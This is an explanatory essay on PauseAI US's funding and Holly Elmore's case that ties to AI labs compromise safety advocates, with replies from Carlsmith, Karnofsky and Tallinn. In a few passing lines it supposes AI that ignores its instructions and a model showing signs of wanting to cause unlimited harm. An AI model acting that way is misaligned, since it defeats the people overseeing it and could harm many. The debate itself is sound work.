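# PauseAI US and the case for refusing AI-company money

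## PauseAI US, its funders and the ties between AI safety and the labs

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) until it is safe to continue. Holly Elmore founded and runs it. The group belongs to the field of AI safety, whose researchers, advocates and donors fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Much of that field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with limited resources. People from EA also went to work for the frontier labs, the companies that train these models, and some put money into the labs.

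PauseAI US presents its distance from AI companies as a reason to trust it. In *please vote for pauseai us in the donation election*, a late 2024 appeal to EA donors, Elmore listed "our independence from both the AGI companies and Open Philanthropy" among the group's merits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the biggest grantmaker in AI safety.

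### From effective altruism to protest

Elmore came to the cause from EA. She holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, organised EA activities there from 2014 to 2020, and then studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht that May (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Elmore left her job to organise for a pause in the United States as an individual, and her project grew into PauseAI US. By the end of 2024 it had three full-time employees: Elmore; Felix De Simone, a former climate campaigner who lobbied in Washington; and Lee Green, who ran operations.

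PauseAI US and the international PauseAI are separate legal entities under different leaders. The international group has been a registered foundation since February 2024, according to PauseAI. When a donor asked why the two did not pool their money, Elmore answered that PauseAI US lobbies and must follow American lobbying law closely. She said Meindertsma's international group had no full-time employees, put volunteers in leadership positions and wanted to pay them stipends, while she preferred to hire staff who would direct volunteers through a fixed programme of protests and lobbying. Elmore thought her own organisation was better run, but acknowledged that she was biased. The international group's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* also calls PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

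A third group, Stop AI, was founded by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience that would break the law. The differences between the groups mattered in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted 34 messages on the international PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. Elmore pointed out that PauseAI US organises through other channels.

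### What it asks for and how it campaigns

The treaty is PauseAI US's main demand, but the group told donors in 2024 that it could do good without winning one. It expected most of its effect to come from shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians will seriously discuss, which would make milder safety measures easier to pass. Elmore's own main worry is human extinction, but she describes the membership as a coalition that includes artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists.

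Protest is the core of the volunteer work. For the first half of 2025, PauseAI US planned a demonstration every quarter, and flyering and a local social event every month. It has protested at the offices of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisation also lobbies, both through De Simone's own meetings and by encouraging constituents to write and call. By November 2024 he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, in both parties, and planned to reach more than 50 others over the next six months. He also ran letter-writing workshops, some of them on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. PauseAI US worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It also worked with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a ballot initiative that would have put a strict-liability version of SB 1047 to California's voters. In April 2026 Elmore was in Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and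 meetings with members of Congress.

### The money so far

PauseAI US has done all this with very little money. Its first funding came from individual donations and one charitable grant to an individual. It then received several "speculation grants", which are quick early awards, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, provides most of the money for SFF's grants. Elmore expected more from SFF's main round in 2024, but PauseAI US received nothing from it and announced in November that it was fully funded only to the end of the year.

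PauseAI US asked the public for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025. Its yearly costs were $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for operations and at most $15,000 for events. Its account on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public view, lists twelve gifts totalling exactly $100,000, which was two thirds of what it had asked for and about a third of a year's costs. The campaign rescued the organisation, but $90,000 came from a single donor, Greg Colbourn, who gave it as one bitcoin. The other eleven gifts ranged from $50 to $5,000.

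Manifund also lent PauseAI US its charitable status for a 5% fee, so that donors could deduct their gifts from tax. That arrangement ended once PauseAI US obtained its own tax-exempt status as a 501(c)(3) charity. PauseAI US has since stopped working with Manifund, citing Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

About a year after the shortfall, Elmore put the annual budget at $440,000, about 50% more than the 2024 plan, still with a staff of three. She aimed to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to build a reserve and partly to hire. *PauseAI US* (2026), a Future of Life Institute (FLI) notice dated 12 May, announced a $200,000 grant to the group to raise public awareness and build community engagement. The grant equals 45% of the annual budget and a fifth of the fundraising goal. According to Goldman, FLI is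 also the largest single funder of the international PauseAI.

Grassroots AI safety groups were still short of money in late November 2026. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates once worked full-time in grassroots advocacy, so this view is informed but not neutral.

### Investors, grantmakers and a marriage

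The larger funders of AI safety have closer connections to the labs, particularly Anthropic. Coefficient Giving began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away the fortune he made at Facebook. It was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that the organisation had given away $7 billion so far, most of it from the couple's fortune, to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI. It was on course to give $2 billion in 2026.

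Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, as did Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, now part of Google, and sat on its board. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was another EA donor, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic, which were sold after the exchange collapsed. Tallinn funds AI safety mainly through SFF, whose grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and through gifts of roughly the same total that SFF does not list. He appoints other people to choose SFF's grantees and generally does not vote on the grants himself. He also co-founded FLI.

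The current value of those early stakes depends on whether the investors kept them. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is 25 times as much in under two years, though new shares will have diluted the older holdings. Austin Chen, who handled the PauseAI US fundraiser at Manifund, discussed how far AI safety funding depends on AI share prices in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI". This is an informed guess about AI investments in general, and it does not establish whether Moskovitz still owns Anthropic shares, how many, or through what vehicle.

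Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He was once the roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, and the couple lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, and the company confirmed the hire to Mathews and Goldman (2025) for *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. His work there included the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its more powerful models.

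Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), prepared for its stock-market listing, names Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. She and the other six co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, has the power to choose most of the board.

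| Who | Connection to Anthropic | Connection to AI safety funding | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invested in the first round | With Cari Tuna, main source of Coefficient Giving's money | Funding |
| Jaan Tallinn | Invested in the first round | Main source of SFF's money; co-founder of FLI | Funding |
| Holden Karnofsky | On staff since January 2025; married to the president | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | Employment and social |
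| Anthropic's founders and staff | Work for the company; many own shares | Donors, or expected donors, to AI safety groups | Employment and funding |

The last column separates financial, employment and social ties, which people in this dispute often conflate. In a funding tie, one party pays the other or owns part of it. An investor in a lab gains when the lab does, and a nonprofit on a grant has a reason to keep its funder content. Employment brings a salary and usually shares, and it affects where a person can hope to work next. A social tie, such as a marriage, a shared house or a long friendship, may involve no payment. One person can have all three kinds of tie. Someone at a charity that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving may have no direct tie to a lab, but Coefficient Giving's main donor once invested in one.

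### Three sources of lab-linked money

"AI-company money" can likewise mean several things, and a group that refuses one sort may accept another. The plainest case is money from the company itself. Anthropic finances its charitable fund with its own stock and matches employees' donations at up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Other money belongs to the people who own or work for a lab. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $112 billion at the share price of late November 2026. The pledge is not binding, as the title of Canelakes's article indicates, and its value will change with the share price. This category also includes gifts from rank-and-file employees and from outside investors such as Tallinn.

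Finally, some grantmakers have personal or financial connections to a lab. The largest of these is Coefficient Giving, which is separate from Anthropic. Most of the money it has given away came from a Facebook fortune.

These channels can overlap. When Anthropic matches an employee's donation, the charity receives both staff money and the company's own. Coefficient Giving has begun to run funds that pool money from several donors, and Semafor describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be a main channel for donations from the new AI fortunes. A charity that takes a grant from Coefficient Giving in future may therefore be taking money that Anthropic's staff earned from their shares.

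PauseAI US worded its claim fairly narrowly. Elmore declared independence from the AGI companies and from Open Philanthropy, and SFF is neither. But the speculation grants that helped keep PauseAI US going in 2024 came from a programme funded largely by an early Anthropic investor.

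## Elmore's argument that lab ties disqualify advocates

### Refused, or never offered?

PauseAI US's independence from Open Philanthropy began when the funder rejected a proposal from Elmore. She had worked at Rethink Priorities, whose main client was Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 she suggested a pause as a new cause for the funder to look into, as she had done with other causes for other people. She told the podcaster Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical answers" about why it could not pursue a pause, though it was paying for brief investigations of much stranger causes. She has since accused its staff of lying to her because they serve Anthropic's interests. The rejection alone cannot establish that, because a funder would have said no whether it thought a pause was a bad idea, doubted a first-time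 founder, or was protecting a friend's company.

In late 2024, in the same campaign that advertised the group's independence, Elmore told donors that "Open Phil will not fund us for political reasons". She also described PauseAI US as a political organisation that many ordinary charitable funders exclude. The independence she advertised had therefore started as a difficulty in raising money. It may still be a merit, since a group can speak just as freely whether it refused a funder's money or was denied it. But a group that refuses an offer gives up money, so a refusal is better evidence of its priorities than never having had the offer.

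In its appeals to donors, PauseAI US has not set out a written gift policy, named an offer it declined, or said what it would do with a donation from an Anthropic engineer. Its page *Donate to help pause AI*, which seeks $10,000 for contact-management software, invites businesses and individuals to sponsor the purchase and have their names featured. The page makes no exception for AI companies, though this is more likely an oversight than an invitation to them. Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* commits the British fact-checking charity to refusing government donations and naming every funder who gives over £25,000 a year. PauseAI US has given its supporters no similar rules against which to check its conduct.

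In a farewell to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Elmore wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. Lab staff could still contact her to pass on damaging information or to get help leaving. She also called herself a hypocrite, because she had been telling people they could not influence the labs from within while she tried to influence EA from within. Leaving was a loss for her, since she called the community a kind of extended family.

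### Four premises

Elmore has not laid her argument out in steps. Pieced together from her posts and the Shapira interview, it runs roughly like this:

- A group that depends on the labs, or on donors with ties to them, will say less against them.
- People who get a salary or status from a lab will find reasons to stay there.
- Friendship with lab staff makes it costly to condemn what they do.
- A pause will only come through outside pressure, so people with these ties cannot lead the campaign for one.

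Elmore thinks people can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. She told Shapira that safety researchers outside the labs "completely depend on the AI companies" to let them examine the models. That is too strong, because anyone can download and study an open-weight model, but it is close to true for the most capable systems. Within EA, she argues, the people at the top decide who gets funding and who counts as an expert, and this limits what everyone else is able to think. She believes most EA objections to a pause come down to fear of losing reputation and access in the industry, which can influence people even if nobody threatens them.

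Discussing salary and status, Elmore says that people who set out to change the industry from within "are quickly captured and then rationalize together". She calls their usual justification, that they had to join because things would have gone worse otherwise, "the Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defence of following orders. She objects that the people who offer this justification also get to decide what would have happened if they hadn't joined. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not refute the justification. Elmore also relies on an untestable claim, that the same talent and money would have achieved more in public campaigning.

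Her best-known target is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In a long essay explaining his reasons, he acknowledged a significant probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout" and his essay "grade A cope". Mordechai Rorvig, who then interviewed her for *Foom* magazine, wrote that her reaction made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. Elmore reposted that passage in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. A reader who also thought Carlsmith had probably decided wrongly asked whether she had explained the charge anywhere.

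She gave Shapira a fuller explanation, saying that Carlsmith had listed the reasons against going, had gone anyway, and seemed to think that listing them was enough. Anyone can check that criticism against his essay. She also said he joined because Anthropic was the most exciting place to be and nobody would punish him for it, which is a guess about his motives. "Rationalising" is also an odd word for someone who published the case against himself, though Elmore would answer that admitting a danger and then contributing to it is worse than failing to see it.

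Shapira objected to this mind-reading. When Elmore claimed that Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, would have preferred a job at Anthropic, Shapira told her she could not know that. Elmore replied that she was willing to speculate more than debate etiquette allows, and that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. But her method cannot clear anyone. If a lab employee admits to mixed motives, that confirms the charge, and if he denies them, that doesn't refute it, because a self-deceived person would deny them too. Salaries surely bias people on average, which is a reason to discount what lab staff say in defence of labs, but this doesn't show which of them are fooling themselves.

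Elmore's argument is stronger in the case of Evan Hubinger, because it rests on something he did. Hubinger helped write Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and, she says, argued to her that such conditional commitments were the way to make labs stop. By her account, Anthropic has since dropped its commitments twice, and he still works there. If he had resigned, his case would have counted against her argument, so it does at least test it. But Hubinger may simply have been convinced by Anthropic's stated reason for the latest revision, which was that if one company holds back alone, less responsible competitors gain an advantage.

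Elmore's argument also covers friendships, which need not involve money. She cites Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and likens him to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank, whose friends all work there, and who comes to feel that he works there too. By her account, when she asked him when he would write about Anthropic abandoning the second version of its policy, he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Shapira pointed out that Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70% and criticises unsafe training practices. Elmore replied that he criticises the models and then happily goes on using them. Mowshowitz's answer about Anthropic does sound like something one says about a friend, but he was describing a delay, and what he eventually published matters more than when he published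 it.

Shapira then asked about himself. He praises Anthropic's coding tool, owns shares in Google and expects to profit from AI's rise before it turns disastrous. He is also a member of PauseAI US. Elmore said that being "invested in the bad future" was "morally corrupting", but she still treated him as an ally. When he asked whether she was going easy on him because they had known each other for years, she conceded that she might be. Her answer supports her point about friendship better than anything she said about Mowshowitz. But Shapira's example complicates the rest of her case, since he campaigns for a pause despite his financial stake in AI.

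Elmore holds that no technical fix can come before governance, because a well-behaved AI would still leave open who controls it. She thinks people inside the labs will not push for the outside control this requires. If she is right, they should not run the campaign, but their bias does not necessarily disqualify them from taking part in it or giving it money. In 2024 Elmore herself described PauseAI US as a complement to more "constrained" lobbyists in Washington, whose requests look moderate next to hers, so the movement has a use for people who cannot say everything they believe.

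### Capture without bad faith

In 2026 a critic within EA made a version of the argument that doesn't rely on psychology and allows that everyone involved may be sincere. It begins with the money that people from EA made at AI companies, which is now starting to flow back through EA's donation channels to nonprofits, including some whose job is to evaluate those same companies.

On this account, capture begins when funding weakens a group's capacity to publish findings that would hurt the funder, even if the group has no such findings. The comparison is with a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs, which would be a bad arrangement even if the drugs were good and the researchers honest.

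The mechanism is selection. Lab employees are likely to give to work they find sensible, such as alignment research or evaluations that fit into company policies, and less likely to give to groups that want their employer to stop. The donors don't have to coordinate or even all agree, as long as shared colleagues, shared advisers and a shared interest in one company's success push their giving in the same direction. Hiring strengthens this effect, because most people who thought Anthropic should not exist never applied to work there.

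KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to charity, in addition to its founders' personal pledges. If that means 5% of the whole company, the promised shares were worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation.

This version came with predictions, unlike Elmore's claims about motive. Within five years, Anthropic wealth should supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than the field's. Funding for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, should grow more slowly than funding for evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds government or other non-industry money. The critic also said what would prove the theory wrong: more than half of the field's money coming from outside the industry, and research by the groups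 it funds leading to binding constraints on Anthropic. Government institutes and foundations with no roots in EA have begun to fund the work, which could dilute the effect.

Elmore's argument is weakest where it infers capture from the fact that donors fund what they believe in, since every cause depends on such donors. This case is different because the donors own part of the companies the nonprofits are supposed to judge. Even so, a group can lose its ability to criticise its funders before it has any reason to do so, and outsiders can't distinguish that group from one that simply agrees with them. The structural version of the argument, based on financial ties, is still stronger because it doesn't require the people Elmore has insulted to be dishonest.

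### Dependence and origin: an invented example

Elmore's case against lab-linked money mixes two objections, one to its source and one to the risk that a group will come to depend on it. An example with invented numbers shows the difference between them.

Suppose a campaign group spends $440,000 a year, and $300,000 of that comes from people who own shares in one lab. The group is deciding whether to attack that lab in public, and each of these donors has a 20% chance of cancelling their gift if it does. The $300,000 might come from one person, or from 300 people giving $1,000 each.

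| Who gives the $300,000 | Average loss from attacking | Chance of losing over half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One shareholder | $60,000 | 20% |
| 300 shareholders who decide separately | $60,000 | Practically zero |
| 300 shareholders who all decide together | $60,000 | 20% |
| One donor with no stake in the lab | Nothing | Zero |

With one shareholder, the group most likely loses nothing, but it has a one-in-five chance of losing 68% of its income and probably closing. A director would think hard before taking that risk. With 300 shareholders acting separately, about 60 leave and the group loses about 14% of its budget, which might mean delaying a hire. The average loss is the same in both cases because the money has the same origin, but the risk of ruin is higher with one shareholder because that person can cause it alone.

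Elmore's premise about dependence is therefore about concentration, and it applies to money from any source. A donor with no stake in the lab doesn't mind an attack on it, but could still silence the group on another subject. AI money differs because it creates pressure on the very subject a pause campaign exists to criticise. Elmore's remark about being invested in the bad future belongs to this second objection. The row where 300 shareholders decide together illustrates the structural argument. Many small donors offer little protection if they all work for one company and take advice from the same people.

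PauseAI US's finances look more like those of the one-donor group than those of the group with hundreds of donors. A grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) covers nearly half of its annual costs. FLI also wants AI development to stop, so it is unlikely to punish PauseAI US for criticising a lab, though PauseAI US might find it harder to criticise FLI itself.

Refusing money can also make a group more dependent on its remaining funders. If the group ends up underfunded, Gates argues, it can develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when it otherwise might.

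### A rule that admits SFF and excludes Coefficient Giving

In one reply, Elmore named SFF among PauseAI US's funders and accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of giving her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. Yet the main donors behind both funders were early investors in Anthropic. It is unclear what rule would accept one funder and exclude the other.

Banning money from lab investors would exclude both SFF and Coefficient Giving, while banning only money from the labs themselves would admit both. A more promising rule would accept an investor's money as long as somebody else chooses who receives it. SFF roughly meets this rule, since Tallinn appoints others to pick the grantees. However, people familiar with SFF disagree about whether he does this to avoid a conflict of interest, and the people he appoints may favour the industry without realising it. Coefficient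 Giving also has professional staff between its donors and its grantees, so this rule does not clearly separate the two.

Personal ties do separate Open Philanthropy from SFF. Elmore has alleged nothing at SFF to match Karnofsky's marriage and his job at Anthropic. She also told Shapira that Open Philanthropy staff privately call Anthropic "our player". If that is true, it is more damaging than the marriage, but she did not say how she knew. A rule based on personal ties would be coherent, but it would be about loyalty and have almost nothing to do with the source of the money. PauseAI US would also need to say how long a tie counts after the person has left the funder.

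The rule that best fits PauseAI US's record is simpler, which is to take money from anyone who will fund a campaign for a pause. SFF did and Open Philanthropy did not. There is nothing shameful in this rule, but it excludes no willing donor, and it would give PauseAI US no reason to refuse Coefficient Giving's money if Coefficient Giving decided to offer it.

PauseAI UK, a separate organisation led by Joseph Miller, has written rules for accepting donations. It runs basic checks on anyone who gives more than £1,000. Donors of more than £10,000 must also say where the money comes from, whether they are acting for anyone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI, other than broad holdings such as index funds. An AI holding does not usually rule out a gift. The group is concerned about donors whose stake might lead them to steer the campaign, for instance towards attacking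 Anthropic and sparing OpenAI. In such cases the board must make sure the gift has no conditions, and the group returns the money if the donor tries to influence strategy. It runs similar checks on influential donor advisers.

Miller's group will also take money from lab employees. He thinks it is at least plausible that some jobs at AI companies help the cause, and he would let a well-meaning person contribute regardless of what he thought of their work. Elmore, who will not be friends with lab employees, has not said whether she would take their money.

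The British policy lets donors stay anonymous to the public, because much of the money on offer comes with that condition, so outsiders have to trust a four-person board. All four are long-standing PauseAI members, and Miller is the only one it has ever paid. The promise to return money applies only when a donor asks for something. It doesn't cover a director who guesses what a large donor would dislike and quietly avoids it, which is the problem Elmore's first premise describes. The policy also sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may supply. Under these rules, PauseAI US could have taken SFF's grants and could take one from Coefficient Giving.

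## The replies from people who work with labs and from funders

### Why Carlsmith joined a company he fears

Carlsmith agrees with much of what PauseAI US tells the public. In the essay Elmore dismissed, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and said Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build it.

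He took the job because he thought he could do something useful in the world as it is. He helps write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should behave and what character it should have. He expects that work to matter more as models surpass people, and he also wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance. He has himself raised the objection that most of the danger may come from AI that ignores its instructions, however well written.

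Carlsmith believes Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with an insider's authority. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, since a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. That is true, but it makes his decision hard to overturn, because even proof that Anthropic was harmful would not settle whether he should leave.

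His most damaging concession is in a footnote, where he says he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would badly hurt its business. He also thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. So the benefits he can count on are mostly ones that wouldn't hurt the business much, whereas dropping out would.

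Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. These terms are generous, and the fact that an employee published such an essay is some evidence against Elmore's premise that people with lab ties will say less. But readers asked why he had not signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He answered that he had doubts about the public-support condition and might still sign. Several Anthropic employees had already signed, so working there did not prevent him from signing.

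Lab staff have also spoken out in larger numbers. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 533 of them from Anthropic. But Dario Amodei signed too, so Anthropic employees could sign without defying the company. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously.

Elmore replied to Carlsmith that listing the reasons against going is no substitute for acting on them. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, her farewell to the EA Forum, she called people who believe they can change a lab's agenda from inside "deluded" and dismissed much of EA as well. A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 objected to this. Another cited a survey of the forum's users in which 26% wanted some form of pause now, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, and only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American lab. A third pointed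 out that the survey didn't address her complaint, which was mainly about people who think the labs may well kill everyone and stay friendly with them anyway. Carlsmith fits that description.

### Taking the shares

In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why someone helping to shape Claude would accept shares in Anthropic, when concluding that the model was unsafe could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and went beyond bias, because a shareholder who sees the facts clearly may still gain from a decision that is bad for the world.

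He still planned to take the shares, at least at first, and to give them up if he later decided he should. He might donate some of the money, but he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He noted that refusing shares would not have removed the problem entirely, because an employee can also worry about losing a salary.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares said the money made almost no difference. The employee had never noticed thinking about the share price when arguing inside the company for something that would lose it business. Another reader replied that people are unaware of much of what influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and named some pressures that seemed stronger: colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside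 knowledge. Elmore makes much the same argument about friendship and status. If the employee is right, a rule about money would not address most of the bias.

Some employees have promised their shares to charity, so they won't profit personally from those shares, but they still have a reason to want the price to rise. Anthropic's matching scheme strengthens that reason. According to one employee, relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their holdings, while later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. With the three-to-one match, the charity loses four dollars per share the employee gives for every dollar the share price falls.

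Owning shares may also make a warning more believable, since a person who calls for caution at their own expense seems to mean it. The reader who raised this point thought it applied mainly inside a company, where colleagues know that everyone's shares would lose value. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

Both reactions followed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees agreed with him, and that sceptics had seen earlier warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". Senator Bernie Sanders took the warning seriously because of its source, saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat, and promised a bill to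 pause AI development. Sanders was easy to persuade because he already wanted AI regulation, but people with lab ties still proved useful witnesses for a pause, whether or not they could credibly lead a campaign for one.

### Karnofsky's case for a careful competitor

Karnofsky has a larger conflict of interest than Carlsmith and a more developed case for working at a lab. He made that case in July 2025 to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

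He argued that a company can reduce the danger in some ways only if it stays near the frontier. It can develop safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as filters that stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. It can try out rules on itself that regulators might later require. It can also study its own powerful models and publish what they can do. He also thinks a responsible company that attracts good staff puts pressure on its competitors to behave better.

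Critics reply that such a company speeds up the race. Many of them see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would like to slow down but fears that the others won't. Karnofsky thinks this is wrong because too many of the people involved don't want to slow down. He said that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. He thinks that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance.

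This is a strong reply to anyone who wants Anthropic to stop alone. But PauseAI US wants a treaty, which would also bind the companies that don't want to slow down. Karnofsky himself told Wiblin that he saw no way to get to low risk without government policy, and that real safety would require everyone to follow the same rules. His disagreement with Elmore is therefore mostly about what to do until such rules exist and who is likely to bring them about.

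Karnofsky drew on Open Philanthropy's work for farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies, one at a time, to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough to get a promise. He estimated that companies had kept about half of their promises, perhaps more, and said this approach works only when the change is cheap for the company.

The example supports Elmore's case at least as well as it supports his. The people who changed the egg business were outside protesters who did not gain their influence by working for egg producers. A pause would also be about the most expensive thing anyone could ask of a lab, so the egg campaign gives little reason to expect a lab to agree to one voluntarily.

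Karnofsky has also said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop when a model could cause unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, his decision would depend on whether announcing the stop would create political will for regulation or just make people laugh. By that reasoning, a public movement like PauseAI US makes a lab more likely to stop by preparing people to take such an announcement seriously, which makes it useful to insiders like Karnofsky even if they would never work there.

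### Does disclosure deal with bias?

Karnofsky has been open about his conflict of interest for years. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for a think tank partly because he is married to Anthropic's president, which made any confusion about his role in grants a problem. A reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in a pause, and asked whether he would reduce that financial stake.

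He answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial about a company she ran even if she owned none of it. He wrote that his conflict "isn't going away". He added that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. He said people would have to decide how much weight to give the conflict while considering his arguments on their merits.

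That is a reasonable request when the evidence is public. Anyone can examine the claim that other labs would carry on without Anthropic, whoever makes it. The request is much less reasonable when the judgement, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, depends on information only the company has. Disclosing a bias also doesn't remove it, or show readers which subjects the biased person never raises and how far to discount what he does say.

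Selling the shares would reduce the bias somewhat, and letting someone independent make the decision would keep the bias from affecting the result. Karnofsky's influence was limited in a similar way in 2024, because his job at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants or other significant resources. By January 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he went on to work on the company's own safety rules. He remained as open about the conflict, but that limit no longer applied. As Wiblin noted, the marriage would have stopped people from seeing Karnofsky as independent wherever he worked, so the move probably did little harm to his credibility.

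He also risks little by talking about pausing the world, since the decision is not up to him. But the remark is useful to campaigners, who can quote the husband of Anthropic's president in favour of their policy. One reader urged him to push for a pause in his new job and mentioned that PauseAI was gaining momentum.

### Tallinn's hedge

Tallinn has given two defences of investing in companies he fears, and he has largely abandoned the first. In 2023 he told Semafor, for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and steer the technology towards safety, but he thought this had failed. He complained that people were concerned in private but in public tried to avoid doing anything about it. His experience supports Elmore, since he was a rich and well-meaning investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and his stake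 did not give him the influence he had hoped for.

He later defended his investments on grounds that do not depend on influence. In an online exchange with a critic of Anthropic's early backers, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have started with venture capital if he had declined to invest. He also said that he gives more when he is richer, and that his investments work as a hedge, because safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

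The critic suggested that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn disagreed and said the founders might even have got a better price elsewhere. The critic came to accept that venture investors could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars at the time. Tallinn granted that having investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. If it did, his reputation may have helped the company more than his money, and another investor could not easily have replaced it.

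He also accepted that the criticism is fair if people should choose the policy they would want everyone in their position to follow. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

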